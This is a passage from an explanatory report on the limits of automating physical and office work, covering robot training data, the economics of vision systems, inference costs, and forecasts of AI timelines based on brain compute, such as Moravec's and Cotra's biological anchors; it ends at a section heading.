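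Collecting more robot training data is slow because someone usually has to operate a robot. According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, most robot models use at least part of Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection that came mainly from laboratories. To add more realistic settings, one contributing project had 50 people across three continents record robots at work, including in graduate students' homes.

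Robot models are also trained with far less compute than language models. Epoch AI finds that by August 2025, the largest models for handling objects typically used about 1% of the training compute of frontier models in other fields. It estimates that training compute for robot models grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to 2025, close to the growth rate at the frontier, so the gap has hardly narrowed. The estimates leave out some important models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, because too little was known about them.

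The 1% figure overstates how much compute goes into learning to move, because most robot models build on a model already trained on text and images, and Epoch AI counts the compute for that earlier training too. The largest known robot-specific training effort used about 10^23 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Ten thousand modern AI chips at 40% utilization could complete that training in about seven hours. Epoch AI doubts that access to chips is the constraint, since many of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train much larger models. It suggests that scarce data and the limits of robot hardware prevent developers from using more compute effectively.

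More compute probably helps when there is enough data. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, combined results from 198 papers and found that robots performed better with more data, larger models and more compute. The variety of the data also matters. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes, and according to Rivière and Denain, it did almost as well in new homes as a model trained on data from those new homes. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that as its models scaled up, they became able to learn from videos of people, which would greatly enlarge the supply of data.

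An experiment by Physical Intelligence tests the value of robot data more directly. The roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday chores such as using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. The company fine-tuned its latest model on each chore, usually with less than nine hours of new data. On average, the robot succeeded in 52% of attempts and completed 72% of a task. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary image-and-text model with no earlier robot training. That model never succeeded and completed only 9% of a task on average.

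General knowledge from the internet plus a few hours of practice was therefore not enough, though the company was testing its own product. The earlier robot training added both data and compute, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. But robot training has so far used little compute compared with language model training, which makes the recordings the more likely reason for the difference.

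Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) finds only a weak connection between advances in frontier models and improvements in robots, because small models already interpret spoken commands and images well enough for robots' needs. This suggests that compute for general models isn't the main limit on robots. SemiAnalysis reports that most leading robot models have between 5 and 14 billion parameters, while frontier language models have trillions. Large models can also be too slow for robots, since a better answer about how to catch a slipping cup is useless if it arrives a second late.

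The weak connection may not last. In a newsletter version of the Foundation's essay, ameliakmichael argues that future frontier models might control robots directly or greatly improve how robot models are trained. Robotics could then advance faster than its own scaling laws suggest.

Developers can also use compute to produce data. According to Understanding AI, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated practice and varied it widely so that the robot would cope with differences between simulation and reality. Nvidia trained models that generate video of possible events, and used them to make training data for its robots. Training the largest of these models took an estimated 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 30 times the compute of the largest robot-specific training run. Epoch AI's 1% figure excludes compute used this way. Moravec predicted in 1991 that robots of the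 2020s would rehearse their work in simulation. If simulated contact becomes realistic enough, developers could use computation to produce useful practice, and his explanation would look considerably more plausible.

### Familiar warehouses and unfamiliar homes

Robots already do some physical work reliably. Rivière and Denain collected the results in the table, mostly from the companies that built the robots. The warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists.

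| Task | Conditions | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and moving varied goods | Working warehouses | Over 99% | About the same |
| Folding napkins | 24-hour run | 99.4% | 60% |
| Sorting packages | One-hour demonstration | About 95% | About 25% |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Developer's tests | 95% | About 20% on simple items |
| Folding jeans | Developer's tests | 75% | 10% or less |
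| Robot Olympics chores | Training for each chore | 52% | 5% to 20% on two of them |

The most reliable robots do simple work in places that people can arrange around them. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm that picks and stores goods, works in an area without people and calls for help with items it can't handle. Arranging the workplace around the robot is Autor's first way around Polanyi's paradox, and it requires no general understanding of objects. This approach doesn't carry over to a home, where people move the furniture and buy new pans.

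Few developers test their robots on new objects in new places. Physical Intelligence has shown a robot folding 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and its π0.5 model can tidy bedrooms it hasn't seen before, though it often needs more than one try. For most other household tasks, Rivière and Denain found essentially no evidence that skills carry over to new settings. They consider this a bigger obstacle than slowness, because a slow robot can work while its owner is out. They also found early signs that general robot models do as well as single-task models. In a Toyota Research Institute comparison with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, a general model fine-tuned for each task matched or beat single-task models in nearly every case.

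### Folding a load of laundry

To fold a T-shirt from a basket, a robot must first distinguish one shirt from the rest of the heap. It then has to find two good places to grip, lift the shirt, shake or pull it flat, check that no sleeve is caught underneath, and make each fold without undoing the last. A shirt can crumple in more ways than a programmer could list, so developers have a person guide the robot through the movement hundreds of times and train a network to imitate the recorded movements.

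Folding cloth suits this method unusually well. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, includes Holson's explanation. A simple pinch is enough to hold cloth, and the robot can see whether it has a grip. Folding takes little force, and an error of one to three centimetres hardly matters. Cloth also doesn't break when dropped, so the robot can try again.

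Small changes to the job remove these advantages. A shirt has to be buttoned before the robot starts. Physical Intelligence's robot takes about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt. The company didn't attempt to have it turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up, because its gripper is too wide for the sleeve. The robot would need a new gripper to do this, however much training or computation it had.

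At the success rates in the table, the robot would fail on about two items in a load of 15 T-shirts and five pairs of jeans. If its failures are independent, it would fold the whole load correctly only 11% of the time. That error rate may be acceptable at home, where the owner can refold two items in a minute, but a hotel that folds thousands of towels a day would need someone to find and correct the mistakes.

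Commercial laundries have made folding easier by giving robots uniform items. DYNA Robotics reports that its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% passed quality checks. In the 24-hour test, its robot folded about 850 napkins without help, or only about one every 100 seconds. That rate is hard to reconcile with 60% of human speed unless the fold was elaborate or the robot spent much of its time waiting.

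Folding is also only part of doing laundry. Someone has to collect and sort the clothes, run the washing machine, move the wet load and put everything away. Robots can do some of this, such as putting clothes in a basket, but Rivière and Denain note that adapting to unfamiliar appliances is still an open problem.

### Driverless taxis

Driving used to be a standard example of work that computers couldn't take over. Autor, Levy and Murnane listed truck driving as non-routine manual work. In 2004, Levy and Murnane argued that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves too many judgments to write down as rules. Yet in 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. Rivière and Denain describe self-driving cars as widely deployed by early 2026, though still within set areas and sometimes with people monitoring them.

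The hardware for impressive demonstrations had existed much earlier. Moravec, in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that robots began to drive long distances at speed in the 1990s, when expensive workstations reached 100 MIPS. About 25 years passed between those drives and Waymo's public service. Part of the reason is that paying customers need much greater reliability than a demonstration does. In the 1990s, Moravec found that customers sent back industrial robots that got lost or fell down stairs after a perfect month. They wanted at least six months between mistakes, but the best robots that planned their own routes could manage only a few days.

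Driving is also easier to learn than housework in some respects. A car has only a few controls, and it doesn't need a sense of touch because the main aim of driving is to avoid touching anything. A car with cameras can record what a human driver sees and does during an ordinary trip. Small errors also matter less. As Rivière and Denain point out, a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. They add that simulations of navigation carry over to reality more reliably than simulations of handling objects.

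Driverless taxis therefore show that machines can learn a skill whose rules nobody can fully state. Their success fits the data explanation well, but compute, sensors and methods also improved over the same 25 years, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Brooks's objection and the developers' replies

Brooks argues that robots lack the right kind of data, and that more of the kind now being collected won't make them dexterous. Figure and Tesla plan to train humanoid robots largely on video of people doing chores. Video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether an object is starting to slip. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at each fingertip.

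He cites an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches, fumbled to turn one the right way round, and took about four times as long, although she could still see and could still feel forces in her muscles. It was one person doing one task, but it shows how much a hand relies on touch even when the person can see what it is doing.

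Brooks also disputes the comparison with earlier successes in machine learning. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from signals that engineers already knew how to record and prepare. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech, and writing had already divided language into symbols. Nobody has a comparable way to store and replay touch. If he is right, larger models and more video will not make up for the missing touch data.

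Physical Intelligence's results show that some delicate tasks need less touch than Brooks's argument suggests. Holson, who works with Brooks at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI, had called using a key without force sensing extremely hard, but Physical Intelligence's robot did it three months after Brooks published his essay. The robot was about five times slower than a person, however, and it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, so Rivière and Denain suspect that it had trained on those particular locks. Its average success rate on the chores was 52%, far below what a customer would accept.

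Two of the company's researchers, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, reply in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that they think robots have been held back by a lack of intelligence, not of good hardware. One way to test this is to have a person steer the robot by remote control, using only its cameras and grippers. If she can do the chore, the body is good enough and the control program is at fault. If she can't, better training on the same robot is unlikely to help. By this test, folding towels is mostly a learning problem, while the dress shirt is a hardware problem. Few developers publish their human operators' results, so outsiders can't classify most other chores this way.

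Brooks expects the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the remaining problem "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025, as Scientific American reports. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to robot makers and Brooks's company sells wheeled robots that compete with humanoids for warehouse work. The closest thing to a counterexample is at the Chinese battery maker CATL, where humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs. CATL claims they do this with 99% reliability at human speed. This is one task in a controlled factory, but it requires real dexterity. If independent figures showed that the robots earn more than they cost, Brooks's forecast would already be wrong.

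## Work that machines can do but not always cheaply

Even when a machine can do a task, an employer has to decide whether the machine costs less than a worker. Many estimates of AI's effect on jobs measure only exposure, the share of tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up. Researchers at MIT included costs in their estimate for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images.

### Five bakers and a camera

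Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, identified 420 tasks in the O*NET database that depend on sight, such as checking products for faults. They asked people who knew each job how accurate a worker has to be. They estimated the cost of building a system that accurate and running it for five years, and compared that cost with what each firm pays people to do the task.

The study's example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. They spend about 6% of their time checking whether ingredients have spoiled, so a perfect camera system would save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or $14,400 a year. The study estimates engineering costs of $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Over five years, with future amounts discounted at 5% a year, these costs total about $2.87 million, while the savings total about $65,000. Even counting only engineering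 costs, a firm would need about 220 bakers for the system to pay off.

Computation is a tiny part of the cost. The study's formula gives an upper bound of about $240 a year for running the bakery's system, so cheaper chips would hardly change the decision.

Visual tasks accounted for 1.6% of US pay outside farming. Only 23% of that pay, or 0.4% of the total, was for tasks that firms would have found worth automating. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the 23% rose to 49%. Even then, the bakery in their example would need about 55 bakers to make automation worthwhile. The share would reach 88% if one system could do a given task for the whole US economy, but they doubted that this would happen soon, because suppliers would have to win over many separate firms and a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound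 images.

Higher accuracy is expensive too. The study's formula implies that halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many labelled images. About 40% of the tasks needed more than 95% accuracy, which is beyond the range of the data behind the formula. The engineering cost estimates are also uncertain, because they come from a single forecasting project that didn't involve images.

The 23% figure is based on costs in 2022 and 2023, when a firm typically had to adapt an image model to each task. If a general model can now recognise spoiled ingredients from a photograph, the bakery can avoid most of the $2.87 million. Svanberg and colleagues expected better general models to lower costs, but not to replace specialised systems entirely, since many firms keep their images private.

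### Stopping short of full automation

The 2024 study assumed that a system either replaces a person on a task or doesn't. In later work, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let each firm choose how accurate a system to build. Its total cost is

cost = labour cost × (1 − δ × r) + AI cost,

where δ is the visual share of the task and r is the share of the visual work that the system takes over. They calculate r from how much uncertainty the system removes. For example, a system might narrow 500 possible species down to a few and leave a zoologist to choose among them.

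To estimate the cost of accuracy, they trained image models with different amounts of data, model sizes and training lengths. One setup they compare uses about 100 times as much computation for training as another. By their fitted formula, this increase raises r from 80% to 91% when the system has to distinguish two categories, and from 35% to 75% when there are 500. Making a good system nearly perfect can therefore cost more than the remaining labour is worth.

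If each firm builds its own systems, 10.8% of the pay for visual work is worth automating, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. If systems are shared across the whole economy, the total is 99.6%, which is still less than 4% of all US pay. Li and colleagues used a different cost model and counted only the visual part of each task, so the 10.8% doesn't mean that automation became less attractive after 2024.

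They conclude that partial automation is often cheapest, even in the long run. Krass, in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, quotes Martin Fleming, a co-author of both studies, who says that full automation is limited to a relatively small number of tasks. The results for individual firms support him, but in the economy-wide case full automation covers 95.8% of the pay for visual work. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how widely firms can share a system.

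### What more calculation per answer achieves

The buyer of a general language model avoids most of the development cost, but every answer uses inference compute. Developers can raise the success rate by letting the model reason for longer, or by letting it try several times and keeping the best attempt.

*The Price of Progress* estimates how much of the recent improvement in test scores came with higher spending per answer. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the log-odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 when the cost of running the test was held fixed. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. Spending mattered less on the mathematics and programming tests, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved those skills without making each answer more expensive. How much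 spending contributed is uncertain even for GPQA Diamond, because controlling for cost made no difference among the seven models that set new records.

For repeated attempts, Fogelson and colleagues give a formula that often fits test results:

share of problems solved = e^(−A × k^(−B)),

where k is the number of attempts per problem, and A and B are positive constants. The table uses A = 1.6 and B = 0.5, chosen for illustration. The last column shows what would happen if every problem were equally hard, with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt.

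| Attempts per problem | Solved, by the formula | Solved, if all problems are equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 60% | 89% |
| 100 | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 95% | Nearly 100% |

Returns diminish faster in the middle column because real tests mix easy and hard problems. The first few attempts solve the easy ones, and most later attempts go to problems the model rarely solves.

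The formula also assumes that something can recognise a correct answer. Programmers can often run automatic tests, but a marketing plan has no equivalent. Suppose a model is right on 20% of attempts, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, that answer is correct with probability

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 71%.

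Only a better checker or a better model can raise this figure, however many attempts the model makes. This limit could be severe on the Remote Labor Index, where an AI judge passed far more work than human evaluators did.

Fogelson and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord as their evidence for sharply diminishing returns on METR's tasks. A simple calculation suggests one possible reason for the pattern. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour, and its chance of success halves with every further hour of task length. With a perfect checker and independent attempts, ten attempts would extend the horizon to 3.9 hours, 100 attempts to 7.2 hours and 1,000 attempts to 10.5 hours, so each tenfold increase in cost adds only about 3.3 hours.

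Real agents may gain even less, because their attempts aren't independent. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest that an agent that lacks a necessary skill will mostly repeat the same failure.

### Cheaper tokens and dearer answers

AI companies usually charge by the token, so the average cost of a successful result is

price per token × tokens per attempt × attempts per success.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on 64 tests. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. But new models were more capable and cost about as much as the ones they surpassed, so the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: about 10% to 59%). Most of this drop came in a few months when important new models appeared, and none came between January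 and July 2026.

The estimate depends on how well test scores measure capability, and some models may have seen test questions during training. When Zhu removed six suspect tests, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated price decline shrank by more than half in two of three versions of the calculation.

*The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running a whole test, which depends partly on how many tokens each model uses. It found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. That is much faster than Zhu's 40%, partly because the paper concentrates on the models that give the best results for their price, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. The two also cover different periods.

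The cost of running the best model available at each date rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models became larger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Zhu also estimated the price per completed task, adjusted for quality, and couldn't establish that it had fallen. This doesn't show that the price stayed the same, because the token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months. The counts also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in a study by Emberson and Roodman. Zhu's data therefore can't be used to test that study's estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

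These results are compatible because they hold different things fixed. The following prices are invented:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's best | $10 | 20,000 | $0.20 | 50% |
| This year's small model | $2 | 20,000 | $0.04 | 50% |
| This year's best | $8 | 250,000 | $2.00 | 70% |

Both new models cost less per token. Compared with last year, the same score costs a fifth as much, but the best available score costs ten times as much. A buyer who uses the best model for one task in 12 and the small model for the rest still pays about $0.20 per task. Her average success rate rises only from 50% to about 52%, so a statistician would need precise data to detect any fall in the quality-adjusted price of her tasks.

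### When a worker is cheaper

For most office tasks, the price of tokens is only part of the cost of using AI. Suppose a task takes a worker two hours and her time costs the firm $40 an hour, so the task costs $80. A model attempts it for $2 and succeeds 60% of the time. The worker spends half an hour checking the result, and if it's wrong, she does the task herself. The expected cost is

$2 + $20 + 0.4 × $80 = $54.

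The model saves $26 per task, or about a third. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

| Change | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| None | $54 |
| Running the model is free | $52 |
| Checking takes 15 minutes | $44 |
| Checking takes 90 minutes | $94 |
| The model succeeds 20% of the time | $86 |
| Ten times the spending per attempt raises success to 75% | $60 |

Each attempt costs $22 to run and check, and each success saves $80, so the model must succeed at least 27.5% of the time to break even. Free computation would save only $2 here, while faster checking would save $10.

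In the last row, the model succeeds more often but the firm pays more. The extra computation costs $18 and saves an average of $12 of the worker's time. If the task took her ten hours instead of two, the same improvement would save $60 and be worth buying. Expensive inference is therefore most worthwhile for long or highly paid work, provided that checking doesn't take much longer too.

If attempts are independent, retrying once after a failure lowers the expected cost from $54 to about $44. But if the model always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, a retry raises the cost to about $63. In that case, the firm would do better to learn which tasks the model can't do and give those directly to the worker.

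We have assumed so far that the worker catches every mistake. If she misses one in ten, and each missed mistake costs the firm $1,000, the expected cost rises to about $91, more than the $80 for doing the task by hand. A fair comparison would also count the cost of the mistakes she makes when doing the task by hand.

The firm may also have to connect the model to its files and train its staff. If that costs $100,000, the firm would recover the money after about 3,850 tasks at the original saving of $26 per task. A large company might do that many in a month, but an office that does ten a week would need more than seven years.

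## Forecasts that start from the computing power of the brain

To predict when machines will be able to do nearly all human work, a forecaster needs some idea of how much computation that work takes. For decades, the human brain was the only example of a system that could do it, so several researchers estimated the brain's computing power and asked when people could afford a computer that matched it.

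### Moravec's chart

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, estimated that the retina does the equivalent of about a billion instructions per second. He multiplied this by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's, and got 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. His earlier calculation, based on the number of nerve cells, had given a tenth as much.

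Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which was roughly Kasparov's equal, used special chips equivalent to a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, and the computation needed to play at Kasparov's level depends on the program. In hippke's tests, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating with the compute of a 1994 desktop. Assuming the same one-thirtieth efficiency, a check against Stockfish would have implied a far lower estimate of the brain's computing power.

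To estimate when computers would match the brain's computing power, Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. It rose a thousandfold by 1940 and another millionfold by 1980. The doubling time then shrank from two years to 18 months, and to about a year by the late 1990s. By extending the curve, he estimated that home computers would match the brain before 2030. He chose $1,000 because he expected humanlike machines to make economic sense only when they cost less than people. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain, but their owners had more valuable uses for them.

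### Four ways to estimate the brain

Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on the same question for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The foundation's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) summarises his four methods.

The method Carlsmith trusted most counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between these cells, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second in total. Carlsmith thought that learning and the brain's other chemical signals probably wouldn't add much, though he considered the question open.

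Another method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith pointed out that besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. The brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, cells, connections or energy use. Scaling up by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain from Moravec's figure, and 10^16 to 10^20 from the neural networks.

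One of the remaining methods uses the physical limit that the brain's energy supply sets on how much it can compute, and the other uses the amount of information that its parts exchange. After weighing all four methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain on any task, and gave a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21.

He estimated how much computing power would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to span the river, but a better design might need fewer. He also warned that his figures assume the right software, which may be very hard to create.

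### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague, dealt with the software problem by estimating the cost of training. Developers don't have to know how to write the program if they can train a model to learn it, so she asked how much compute the training would take. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, applied this to "transformative" AI, meaning a model that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main formula can be written as

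training compute = F × H × N.

F is the compute the model uses to process as much information as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. N is the number of training examples. It grows with the number of parameters, which she expected to be about 3 × 10^14. H, the effective horizon length, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. H is very short for a model that predicts the next word, but might be years for one that runs a company.

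Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and split it into three ranges. She added three other anchors, based on a human childhood and youth, on the size of the human genome, and on the whole of evolution. Epoch AI gives these medians and weights in its guide to her report:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much as a brain's first 32 years | 10^28 | 5% |
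| Short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the nerve-cell activity since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. In the medium case, a typical horizon is about 30,000 seconds, or nine hours. Multiplying that by 10^16 FLOP per second and about 10^14 examples gives the median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

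For the lifetime anchor, 32 years of brain activity at 10^15 FLOP per second come to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised the median to 10^28, partly because engineers' products are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because a low figure would have meant that the game-playing systems of 2019 were already close to transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with about as much computing power as a nematode worm.

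Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford this much computation. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output, and that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She arrived at an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded her median to 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

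### Davidson's gap between some tasks and all tasks

Cotra's forecast has a single threshold, but AI can take over some work long before it can do all of it. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, introduced in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, covers the period in between. Davidson defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. He estimated how much effective compute must increase to get from AI that can do 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value, to AGI.

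Davidson's central estimate for this gap was a factor of 10,000. He based it on several kinds of evidence, including how AI's abilities grow with model size and how animals' behaviour varies with brain size. If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, crossing the gap would take ten years. He expected it to take about three, because AI that does a fifth of cognitive work would attract more investment and help to design better chips and algorithms. With his preferred settings, the model predicted full automation in the early 2040s, about ten years earlier than Cotra's original forecast.

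The gap matters more to workers than the final date does. If the gap is a factor of 100, little time would pass between the first large losses of work and the last, while a factor of a million could spread them over decades. But nobody directly measures what share of the economy's tasks AI could do, so estimates of the gap rest largely on judgment.

### Do brains and machines compute alike?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects the whole approach. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains the objection by comparing AI to other machines. Cars don't contract leg muscles, planes don't flap their wings, and telescopes differ from eyes by many orders of magnitude. An AI program will likewise use computation in its own way, so Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect it to need about as much as a brain does, or as much as evolution did.

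Yudkowsky also argues against the idea that better methods just reduce the compute needed at a steady rate. At Cotra's rate, ten years of progress in methods cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 8 to 16. This implies that the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, if given 8 to 16 times its computing power. Yudkowsky finds this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to publish ways of training deep networks.

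Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, argues in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targets assumptions Cotra explicitly didn't make. She was estimating when one brute-force route, training a very large model, would become affordable. Researchers might find a cheaper route first, so her estimate is something like a latest date. This argument holds for the larger anchors if training a big model can succeed at all. It doesn't justify treating the median as a best guess, because a best guess depends on how fast methods improve.

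Newer weather forecasting and chess programs match older ones with a small fraction of the computing, which supports Yudkowsky on this point. If the computing needed for one well-defined task can fall that far, the brain's computing power is a poor guide to how much a machine will need in a particular year.

### Hardware without the method or the data

Another objection accepts the comparison with the brain but denies that computing power is what's missing. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post, treats capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest AI projects was doubling every 3.5 months, and the post reports that two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute disagreed about what this implied. Ryan Carey thought the growth would soon take projects past some interesting milestones. Ben Garfinkel concluded,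 more pessimistically, that if recent progress had taken so much extra compute, each addition must be achieving less than people had supposed.

One of Carey's milestones was the compute a brain uses in 18 years, which is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP at 10^16 FLOP per second. GPT-4 passed it in 2023 with roughly three times as much, about when Carey had expected. Carey had also predicted that the field would then have to wait for better algorithms. GPT-4 didn't have a teenager's abilities, and METR estimated its time horizon at 3.5 minutes, which suggests that this prediction was right.

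A commenter on the post made the same point by comparing the chess and Go program AlphaZero with a blackbird. By a rough count of nerve cells, the two had about the same computing power, but a blackbird copes with an open world and can't practise by losing millions of games. The author replied that training a network resembles evolution as well as learning, so a fair comparison should include the blackbird's ancestors. Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10^13, which reflects this disagreement.

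Data is a separate problem. In *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), Daniel Dewey combined Carlsmith's figures with scaling laws and estimated that a model matching everything a brain can do in one second might need between 10^12 and 10^26 training examples. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was trained on 3 × 10^11 tokens. Dewey thought that simulations and models practising against each other could supply much of the missing data, and that many tasks would need far less. He later noted that the scaling laws he used predated evidence that favoured training smaller models on more data.

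Simulation works well as a source of training experience for games and for code that a program can test, but so far it has worked less well for robots and for work whose results take years to judge. Cotra allows for slow feedback in the long-horizon anchor by multiplying the compute, but assumes that the experience exists or can be generated.

### What the forecasts got right about compute

Moravec's hardware forecast was very close for one made three decades ahead. In 2020, according to Open Philanthropy, a chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10^14 FLOP per second. If prices halve every 1.7 to 2.5 years, that performance would cost $1,000 between about 2026 and 2028. The comparison is inexact because an instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP and these are peak speeds.

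Cotra's forecast of raw computation was also good. Her spreadsheet assumed that in 2025 the largest training run would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released that year, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median of $35 million for the most expensive training run by 2024. Cotra's $1 billion was probably too high, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, but it was proportionally much closer than the superforecasters' median.

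Cotra's large error was to underestimate how quickly methods would improve. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Alexander, 2026) uses growth rates from Epoch AI and gives the measured figure as about 3 times. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower pace than the study found because progress on a well-defined test might not carry over to a transformative model. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

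The effect is easy to see with the medium-horizon anchor, which needs 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods:

| | Cotra's assumptions | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run in 2025 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Gain from better methods, 2020 to 2025 | 4-fold | About 240-fold |
| Growth in effective compute after 2025 | 2.5-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
| Date of reaching the anchor | About 2044 | About 2030 |

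Almost all of the 14-year difference comes from the second and third rows. For the short-horizon anchor, Cotra had assumed that methods would improve at most a hundredfold by 2100, but at the measured rate that much improvement took less than five years.

The last column is much less certain than it looks, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ greatly and some of the gains may appear only in very large models. Reaching the anchor in 2030 would also take about 600 times as much raw computation as in 2025, but Whitfill and colleagues expect compute growth to slow after 2028.

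Alexander also cites John Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model, which moved its date for AGI from 2040 to about 2030. Alexander attributes the change to faster growth, but that alone moved the date only to late 2034. Crox also assumed that 2024 models could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which cut the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. This assumption is a judgment about abilities, and better data on chips and algorithms can't confirm it.

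### What they got right about abilities

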